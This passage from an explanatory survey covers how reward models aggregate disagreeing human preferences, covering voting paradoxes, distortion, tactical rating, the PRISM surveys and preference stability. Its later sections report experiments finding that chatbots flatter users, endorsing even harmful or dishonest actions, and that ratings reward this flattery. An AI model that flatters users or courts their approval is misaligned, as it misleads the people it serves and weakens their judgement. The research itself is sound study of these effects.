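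Now suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve the big difference in warmth, and training fits those first, putting a weight of 0.998 on warmth and 0.055 on accuracy. The accurate answer then scores −0.09 and the plain one 0, even though the only rater preferred the accurate answer. With several raters, disagreement limits the weights even without an imposed constraint, because any large weight makes the reward model badly wrong about some rater's preferences.

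Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. Unanimity holds for weighted sums if the comparisons cover all kinds of difference evenly and the differences are all equally large, though the majority axiom can fail even then. No developer has data like that, but the result suggests choosing more carefully which pairs to show people.

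These proofs show that failures can happen but don't estimate how often they do. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that thousands of raters rarely all agree, and they think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few principles written by the developer, such as helpfulness and honesty. Breaking it would then mean rewarding an answer that is worse on every one of those principles.

Xiao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits them with showing that, if a single evaluator labels each comparison, reward modelling satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks first any answer that beats all the others.

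That assumption accounts for the difference. With one label per pair, every contest in the data is a complete win for one side, so the average win rate counts contests won. B's 100-0 victory over C, which lifted it above A, counts for no more than a narrow one. But one person's label now decides each contest. Suppose a different person, drawn at random, labels each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its contests 36% of the time, and B wins both of its contests 40% of the time. On this reading, the guarantee covers the labels that the developer happened to collect, which may not match what most people want. A reward model also gives similar answers similar scores, so in practice it probably pools single labels from similar pairs, which makes the size of the majority matter again.

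### Majorities that go in circles

In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise in majority preferences even if each person's own ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank answer A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

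Giving each answer a single score can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a two-to-one split only when the winner's score is about 0.69 higher than the loser's. Three such gaps add up to 2.08, but the score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. Training settles on equal scores, as if people had no preference between any two answers.

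Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also analysed how likely cycles are when at least three labellers each rank all the answers without ties, with rankings drawn at random from a model in which some answers tend to rank higher than others. As the number of answers grows, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, and the chance that some answer beats all the others falls towards zero. With three labellers, the chance of such a winner shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so 100 times as many answers make a winner about a tenth as likely.

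A language model can write an enormous number of answers to one prompt, so large numbers are the right case to study. The random rankings are less realistic, because Liu and colleagues require that no answer be more than a fixed factor more attractive than another, whereas nearly all real raters prefer sense to gibberish. The first result needs only a single cycle, which would hardly matter to users if it were among thousands of mediocre answers. The lack of an overall winner is more troubling, because whichever answer the developer picks, a majority prefers some other answer.

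Dong and colleagues found a related problem in data on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers. A crude reward model makes errors because it doesn't distinguish between some answers. A finer model does, but the extra distinctions expose more preference cycles, which no score can fit. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so a more sophisticated reward model doesn't necessarily represent people's preferences more accurately.

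### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

Axioms don't measure how badly off users end up. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured this with distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best average satisfaction any model could give users and the average they get from the trained model. A distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half the average satisfaction that was possible.

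Their generous assumptions are that the raters are a random sample of users, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and each prompt can be analyzed separately. Each user gets between 0 and 1 unit of satisfaction from each answer. She chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in her own satisfaction, multiplied by a number β, in place of the gap in scores. A higher β makes choices more decisive. At a β of 5, someone who gains a full unit from the better answer picks it 99.3% of the time.

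Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate how this loss arises with an imagined chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, American federal aid for students from low-income families. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information is worth 1 unit to the 4% of students who need it and nothing to the rest, who would gain 0.02 from reading something else. With β at 5, customers choose the information in only 49.6% of comparisons, so the reward model gives a higher score to leaving it out. Average satisfaction is then 0.019, compared with 0.04 if the information were included.

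The comparisons hide how much the 4% care. Their gain is 50 times as large as anyone else's, but it only raises the chance of choosing the better answer from 52.5% to 99.3%. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This comes to 2.53 at a β of 5 and 1.08 at a β of 1. People choose more erratically at the lower β, but their choices reveal more about how much they care, because their chance of picking an answer rises almost in proportion to what they gain from it.

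The worst case also depends on the training method. For large β, a pooled reward model's worst case is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. When training must keep the model close to its starting point, as developers usually require, the worst case grows exponentially with β. If, in addition, the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently, the worst case cannot be bounded in terms of β. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion. Nash learning, an alternative method, stays at about β/2 in all these cases.

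These are worst cases, so a typical population may lose far less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if disagreement is spread in the same way for every answer, the pooled reward model ranks answers correctly by average satisfaction. The ranking may be wrong when some answers, such as the grant information, divide people more than others do.

Asking each person for more than one comparison would help. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under certain conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person can distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. The time someone takes to choose also partly indicates how strongly they feel.

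### What each remedy gives up

The main alternatives give quite different results in the 60-40 example. Where satisfaction matters, the table assumes that each step down a person's ranking lowers their satisfaction by half a unit.

| Approach | Result in the example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min objective | A a third of the time, B two thirds | Some average satisfaction, and any weight for numbers |
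| Nash learning | Always A | The wishes of the 40% who rank A last |
| Rule that enforces axioms | A | The size of each majority |
| Cautious use of a distributional reward model | B | Answers that divide people |
| Separate models | A for 60%, B for 40% | A shared default |

A max-min objective maximises the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off. Here both groups get two thirds of a unit, slightly less than the 0.7 average if the model always gave B. The method requires knowing which groups exist and how satisfied each one is, which pooled comparisons don't reveal. It would also give ten people with extreme demands as much influence as ten million others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise in which the developer maximises average satisfaction but caps the harm to any person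 or group. Max-min is a special case of this approach, which assumes that a weighted sum of known features captures each person's preferences.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a model that predicts what share of people would prefer one answer to another. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that compare well with those of any rival model. For a single prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery, a random mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes this rule as a replacement for the Borda count. In the three-way cycle, the model would give each answer a third of the time, so a user who asked the same question twice might get different answers.

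Liu and colleagues present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when no answer beats all the others. In the 60-40 example, A beats every other answer, so the model always gives A, and two users in five get the answer they like least. Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction, but a developer worried about minorities might reasonably prefer the Borda count here.

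Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both of their axioms. It ranks first the answer that beats the most others by majority vote, choosing only among answers that the reward model's features allow to rank first. It fills the remaining places the same way and never contradicts a unanimous preference. The rule treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. It also requires the developer to estimate from samples which answer the majority prefers in every pair. And two sets of raters that separately produce the same ranking can produce a different one when combined.

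Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the training data didn't show which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. For one version of their model, the rate was 32% when they used its average score, but 13% when they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

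The improvement came from judging answers by the low end of their range of scores, since the range did nothing by itself. This suits dangerous requests, where an answer that alarms some raters is probably a bad one. As a general policy, it would penalise everything controversial, including the grant information if enough raters disliked it. Developers can still use the range to see where people disagree, which a single score hides.

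The last option is to allow more than one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe sets of reward models that together reproduce the split in a population's preferences, and personalised models that estimate each user's preferences from a few choices. Personalisation avoids much of the conflict over matters like tone, but it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Developers still need a default for new users and for questions on which one user's choice affects someone else.

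### Raters who answer tactically

The example so far assumes that everyone answers honestly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count may give people a reason not to. The 60% who want A could pretend to prefer C to B. If a little over a third of them did so, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would get the highest reward. They wouldn't have to lie about A, and each false label would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

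People may not bother to try to sway the result. One rater among thousands has almost no influence, and a paid annotator mostly wants to satisfy whoever checks the work. An organised group of users with a thumbs-down button has more influence and a clearer motive.

Some rules, such as one that counts only majority contests, would have resisted this tactic. Under that rule, A would already win, and the 40% could not change the result by reporting different preferences, because they already rank A last. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that always picks a single winner from three or more options is open to tactical voting, unless one person decides everything.

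Rules that use chance can avoid this. One such rule picks a rater at random and follows her preferences, so nobody gains by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can build a single model with the same expected effect on everyone's satisfaction as this rule. In the example, the random rater would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average satisfaction of 0.64, compared with 0.7 for the compromise.

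They also describe a rule that takes a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only which side people are on. Exaggerating then achieves nothing, but someone who cares a lot has no more say than someone who barely cares. Both results assume that the developer has everyone's stated preferences in full. When it has only noisy labels, it can estimate each labeller's preferences separately and take the median. Wojtowicz and colleagues credit this method to Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) and describe it as approximately proof against manipulation.

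### When the raters change and nobody's mind does

A group of raters who report their preferences honestly can still change the default if the group grows or shrinks. In the example, let p be the share of raters who rank A over B over C, while the rest rank B over C over A. A's average win rate is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so the Borda count switches from B to A when p passes two thirds. Other rules switch at different values of p, or never switch.

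| Rule | p = 45% | p = 60% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | B | B | A |
| Majority contests or Nash learning | B | A | A |
| Max-min objective | A a third of the time, B two thirds | The same | The same |
| Random rater | A 45% of the time | A 60% | A 70% |

A developer could raise the share of raters who put A first from 60% to 70% by hiring a new labelling contractor, launching in another country, or moving its feedback button to where different people notice it. The reward model would then favour A, exactly as it would if a quarter of the raters who used to put B first had changed their minds.

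When a vote is close, a small change in the mix of raters can reverse the result. In the college example, students who need the grant make up 4% of customers, and the reward model favours leaving the information out. If they happened to make up 5% of the raters, responses that include the information would win 50.1% of comparisons, and the reward model would favour including it.

Max-min doesn't depend on group size. This is an advantage if the raters are unrepresentative but a drawback if the users themselves have changed, since a group could grow from 10% of users to 90% without affecting the default. Following a random rater changes the default gradually as the mix of groups changes. Under rules that pick a single winner, the default stays the same until the mix has shifted enough to change the winner, and then it changes abruptly.

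*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't optimise for society's preferences. Pollsters usually correct for this kind of error by giving under-represented groups more weight. A developer could do the same, but only for rater characteristics it has recorded. If it knows its raters' countries but not their incomes, it can't correct the error in the college example.

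The developer also has to decide which population the raters should represent. Suppose the people who put A first are 60% of users but send 75% of the messages. The developer will train its model to favour B if it samples users, but A if it samples conversations.

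## Surveys of what users want, how they differ and how stable it is

The voting examples assumed complete, honest rankings, but developers have to learn what people want from a model by asking them or watching what they do. Much of the public research on this is based on a survey of 1,500 people in late 2023.

### What people asked for in 2023

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited about 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matching both samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran smaller studies in 33 other countries. Participants filled in a survey and then talked with some of 21 language models, rating the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.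 Two conversations could be about anything, two had to involve the person's values, and two had to concern something controversial where they lived.

People largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They rated the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of a model being aligned with their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so about a third of people gave scores outside the range from 28 to 80. A developer can therefore pursue accuracy without choosing between users, but users disagree about whether a model should share their values at all.

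Differences between countries are harder to read from these data. Participants' backgrounds had some effect on what they talked about, but each of the 22 topics that emerged drew prompts from a wide mix of people. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely rated the same reply. If Chileans gave lower scores than Britons, they might have had higher standards or asked harder questions. The samples were also small outside Britain and the United States, with 91 people born in South Africa, 69 in Mexico and 60 in all of Asia.

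### The same people 22 months later

In September 2025, 530 of the 1,500 participants came back for a second study. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found that among them the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%.

Their wishes seemed to have changed much less. In 2023, each of them had written a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. When the researchers showed them that text again, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Participants could then edit the text to match their preferences, and 47% did, changing about 121 characters on average, or some 20 words.

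At least 206 people both said the old text still held and altered it, since 488 said it held and 248 altered it. Some only fixed the spelling, but others added exceptions, tightened safety limits or dropped a rule.

Showing people their old answer probably inflated the 92%. They had written the text themselves, agreeing took one click, and the question came at the end of a session that lasted 52 minutes on average. Instructions such as "be accurate and polite" are also hard to disagree with, so someone who would have written something quite different from scratch could still find nothing wrong with the old version. A fairer test would have asked a random half of the participants to write new instructions before they saw the old ones.

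Kirk and colleagues also compared the topics in the two sets of instructions. Of 20 topic clusters, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%. But the 2025 instructions are the 2023 texts with any edits participants chose to make, and 53% made none, so this comparison also depends on the old answers. It is also unknown whether the 970 people who didn't return would have been as content with what they had written.

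### Whether old ratings still work

The main experiment in *PRISM-X* gives better evidence, because nobody reminded participants how they had rated replies in 2023. The researchers used those ratings to train two versions of a small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short numerical code for each person, which was inserted before each prompt so that the same question could produce different answers for different people.

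A third model received a written description of the person instead, based on her demographics or on a summary of her 2023 data, and sometimes ran on a larger version of Llama. The fourth was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. Participants talked with all four side by side without knowing which was which.

| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with unchanged Llama | Hypothetical weekly price, compared with unchanged Llama |
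|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unchanged Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People still preferred models trained on ratings they had given nearly two years earlier. The preference held even in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the 2023 study had not included. This is evidence that people's tastes are stable, though mostly the tastes they share, since training on pooled data achieved three quarters of the gain in ratings.

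The personal codes added only 1.5 points. Individual tastes may be minor next to shared ones, they may have changed since 2023, or the typical participant may have supplied too little data to reveal them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that even the pooled model may have given somewhat personal answers to people who returned to the same topics in the same style. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations are correct.

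One shared preference was for longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant chose it, and the two trained models wrote longer replies than the others. Controlling for length considerably reduced the pooled model's advantage, but the personalised model kept a significant lead over unchanged Llama. The written descriptions led to the shortest replies, which explains much of their poor performance. Larger commercial models may use such descriptions better.

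Training on the 2023 ratings also raised sycophancy by 0.5 points and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by GPT-5.4. In 2025, participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after controlling for length. The preference for flattery seems to have lasted at least as well as the written instructions. A developer acting as a delegate would count it as stable, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was a considered preference, because people judged each conversation within minutes.

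Participants found it more acceptable for a model to learn about them from their ratings or written instructions (74 points on average) than from their demographics, chat history, psychological traits or facial expressions (52 points). They thought chat history would be useful but felt that it left them with less control.

### Standing in for users

Surveys would cost much less if a model could answer for the users. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o simulate each participant from the person's demographics, written instructions and description of their own values. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as the real users did. This is encouraging, but a ranking of only four models is limited evidence.

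Simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. A simulated user picked the real person's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When given the real person's transcripts to judge, it did so 40% of the time. Simulated users were also biased towards whichever model came first, ranking it best in 45% of trials, compared with 7% for the last. They avoided subjects that real participants brought up, such as abortion and immigration to Britain.

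GPT-4o was an old model by the time the study appeared, and newer models may simulate users better. But even a better simulation would not help a developer detect when users have changed their minds, because it would still be based on what they said in 2023.

### Answers that changed within days

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, based on eight facts such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which came up twice in every session. The researchers tried to stop people from recognising the repeated pairs by reordering the facts and often switching the patients' sides. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, typically about two days apart.

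People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The "usual" answer is whichever one the person gave more often, so someone choosing at random would depart from it only 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten showings. On the most difficult pairs, people departed from it more than half as often as they would have by choosing at random. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient.

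Some of these happened within a single session of about 22 minutes, so they can't all be changes of mind. To look for slower change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models agreed. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation between agreement and the gap between sessions was weak (−0.12).

They also trained small neural networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, errors clearly grew over time in three of the four tests. The rise was smaller for everyone else. The claim that AI trained on old answers goes out of date is therefore fair for a large minority of participants but weak for the rest.

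It isn't clear what a developer should do about this. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired. The choices look the same either way, so a developer that gave older comparisons less weight would favor later choices whether they reflected learning or tiredness. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

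### Lasting wishes and wavering verdicts

The two studies probably don't contradict each other. *PRISM-X* asked whether people still held certain principles, while the kidney study asked people to decide cases where principles conflicted. Someone can believe for years that a long wait and dependent children should both count in a patient's favor, and still waver when one patient has waited longer and the other has more children. Similarly, it is easier to reaffirm that a chatbot should be honest and kind than to choose between a more honest reply to a bad poem and a kinder one.

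People's specific judgements about chatbots are also unstable. Participants in *PRISM-X* both rated and ranked the four models at the end of each trial, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time, even though each person was judging the same conversations in the same sitting.

Still, the studies differ in method as well as subject, and part of the gap could arise because one displayed the earlier answer while the other disguised it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show people the same pairs of chatbot replies two years apart and ask others to write general instructions twice within a week without seeing their first attempt.

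The distinction matters because developers write behaviour specifications mostly as general principles but train reward models on specific judgements. If people waver independently of one another, a large sample averages out the wavering and the model's default behaviour stays steady. This doesn't work for a personalised model, which may have only a few dozen judgements from each person. Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias, such as tired annotators all judging by whatever is easiest to notice.

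### Options that people never see

People can rate only the replies they are shown, and those replies may not differ in ways they care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had selected three of the replies to express different values, and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer.

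The values came from two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious beliefs to secular reasoning. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security (survival values) to concern with individual autonomy (self-expression). To someone grieving a loss, for instance, one reply might mention the support of her faith and another might say that healing takes time.

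In all five countries, people's choices were spread widely over both scales, but the English replies of 21 leading models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model had on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

The 41% figure warrants some caution because some of the variation among people is due to chance. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, a person's position on each depends on about seven choices, and even someone who chose at random would often end up far from the middle. Each model's position, however, averages over all the prompts, and chance can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

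That lean affects what a developer can learn from ratings. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from the same model, the set included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30%. A religious user shown four secular answers will pick the one she likes best, and the developer will treat her choice as a sign of satisfaction even if she would have preferred a religious answer.

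Zhang and colleagues raised those shares to 60% and 53% by asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". They then trained models towards each of the four values, using prompts from PRISM. Fine-tuning hardly worked with the original replies, which came from 21 different models, but models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied replies beat their untuned versions about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such data, but not whether users would like the outcome.

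Meta has published a dataset built this way, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how far people disagree about them, which the PRISM data don't allow.

### Whose opinions models reflect

Other researchers compare models with opinion polls instead of users' ratings. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), to see which groups a model's answers most resemble. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) applied this test to seven open reward models, using 493 questions and 60 demographic groups.

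The reward models differed considerably in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best. Their rankings of the 60 groups, ordered by how closely each model matched them, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well. Prompting a reward model to take a particular group's view didn't remove the bias.

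The test can rate a reward model that favours the minority's answer as better aligned than one that favours the majority's. It turns the reward model's scores for the answers into percentages, using the same exponential formula as the Bradley-Terry model, and compares them with the percentages in the poll. Suppose the public splits 60-40 on a question. A reward model that scores the majority answer 5 points higher comes out at 99-1, which is 39 percentage points off. One that scores the minority answer 0.1 points higher comes out at about 48-52, only 12 or 13 percentage points off, so it counts as better aligned. But a developer who trained a chatbot on the second model would be pushing it slightly towards the minority's answer.

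Yang sensibly gives more weight to the order of the groups than to the raw scores, but a similar effect might influence the order too. If a reward model's percentages are nearly even, groups whose own answers are evenly divided will look closest to it. The seven reward models also date from around 2023, and those used to train today's commercial chatbots are private.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) extends the comparison beyond the United States. The models it tested were closer to public opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar and Egypt. Prompting them in a country's own language brought them closer to opinion there in more than 82% of 240 tests. They also matched present-day opinion better than opinion from earlier years. This last result doesn't by itself show that developers respond to users, because a model could pick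 up current opinion from recent text in pretraining.

A model can also match someone's opinions without giving her what she wants. A person who asks about immigration may want arguments she hasn't heard, and the PRISM participants were divided on whether a model should align with their values. Polls can show that a model leans towards some groups, but not whether it serves those groups better.

### From answers to responsiveness

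People often choose something different from what they say they want. In the 2023 data, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important in the survey and their reasons for preferring a particular reply. In *PRISM-X*, the model people liked best was also the one they wrote to first, or most, in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance. But behaviour isn't obviously a better guide to what people want. They may write more to a model because it keeps misunderstanding them.

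None of these samples represents the people who use a given chatbot. Of the 530 people who returned for *PRISM-X*, three were born in India and one in China, and none lived in either country. The YouGov samples represent whole populations, so they include people who never use a chatbot and don't weight people by how much they use one. A developer could draw a representative sample from its list of users, but outsiders don't have that list.

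A developer can't tell from a score of 88 for the importance of accuracy whether its model is accurate enough. Only a relative question, like the pollsters' question about spending, would show that.

Responsiveness is the hardest of the three tests to apply because it requires measuring both what people want and what the model does at least twice. A single survey, such as OpenAI's on its Model Spec, can't do that. *PRISM-X* comes closest because it surveyed the same people on two dates, but it didn't record how the chatbots they used in daily life had changed in between.

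The only wish that became significantly more common between 2023 and 2025 was for personalised guidance. Personalisation became a standard feature of commercial chatbots in the same period. Developers may have responded to their users, or users may have come to want what developers had started to offer. To find out which, researchers would have to ask fresh samples of users the same questions before and after each release, and give each version of the model the same prompts.

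## Experiments on whether feedback measures what users want

Surveys record what people say they want from a model, but developers train largely on how people react to it. This training will follow users' considered preferences only if their reactions match those preferences. Researchers have tested whether they match by changing how a model behaves and comparing users' ratings with how else the change affected them.

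### Higher ratings for taking the user's side

The best-known of these experiments appeared in *Science* in March 2026. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted the writer in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of actions that were harmful, dishonest or illegal.

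The main reported result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is best read as a gap of 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts that readers had collectively condemned. Some individual readers probably sided with the writer, so the comparison makes humans look stricter than they are.

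The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute adapted from Reddit and read one reply, which either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight turns. The table shows how much sycophancy changed participants' answers, in points on seven-point scales.

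| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

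Making the reply warmer or more machine-like had no significant effect on the first two outcomes. Telling participants that a human had written it didn't either, although they trusted the reply more when they believed this. A developer therefore couldn't remove the effect by making its model sound less friendly or reminding users that it is a machine.

These results show that a developer who trains on quality ratings, or on whether people return, will reward a model for taking the user's side. They are weaker evidence that users were worse off by their own standards. A crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had established who was at fault in the live chats, so some of those participants may have been right to feel justified.

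The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism rather than flattery. Since each person saw only one kind of reply, nobody chose flattery over another kind.

### Choosing between styles

In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans described a personal problem and had a three-turn conversation about it with each of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported their views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. Participants didn't know which version was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

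People who chose the flattering style were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that a choice between two answers can measure something users value without measuring the quality of the help. Setting the default by majority choice would also impose flattery on the 45% who preferred another style.

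This preference partly conflicts with what people say they want from AI. In a separate study of 228 people, some participants were asked about a conversation with a chatbot and others about one with someone close to them. The second group rated emotional support as much more important, by 0.77 standard deviations, but the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated information and practical advice. These answers may reflect what people want on reflection, or people may not have realised how much they would enjoy being understood by a chatbot.

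To study longer use, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three styles or to no AI at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their preference for asking friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker.

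These effects are small. The sycophantic model did not significantly change how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by other people, or their intellectual humility. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support might do harm.

Still, the ratings did not reflect the fall in satisfaction. Throughout the three weeks, participants found the sycophantic model more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it. A developer that collected ratings after three weeks would still have concluded that flattery was working.

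### The first conversation and the twentieth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a different result for relationship-seeking behaviour in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, joking and claiming feelings), using a steering vector, which is a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait.

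The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers also varied whether people discussed emotional or political subjects and whether the model could access earlier chats.

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points on average over the month.

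First impressions therefore overstated the advantage almost threefold, but the ranking was correct. The overstatement would matter little to a developer choosing only between these two kinds of model. It matters more when the developer adds engagement ratings to scores for accuracy or safety, because an advantage of 11 points can outweigh a loss of accuracy that an advantage of 4 could not.

Measuring success by whether people come back could also mislead a developer, because growing demand for a model may not mean that it is serving people better. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. As relationship-seeking models' advantage in liking shrank, their users became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness increased more steeply than it did with relationship-avoiding models. After the month, their interest in future AI companionship was also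 5.8 points higher, but relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the model more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. "Dependency" is a strong word for this, since the researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Another 45% came to both like and want the model more.

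The most appealing version was only moderately relationship-seeking, at +0.5. Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 on the same scale. They also found that relationship-seeking rose by about a point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The rise would be expected if developers were following users' immediate approval, but it could also have other causes, such as companies deliberately giving their models more personality.

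It isn't clear why relationship-seeking became less appealing over time while flattery did not. A supportive answer may keep its appeal because it addresses a new problem each time, whereas jokes and claims of feeling become familiar. The two trials also differed in their models, countries and questions. Whatever the reason, collecting ratings later would make a developer less wrong about relationship-seeking, but not necessarily about flattery.

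### What training does to a signal

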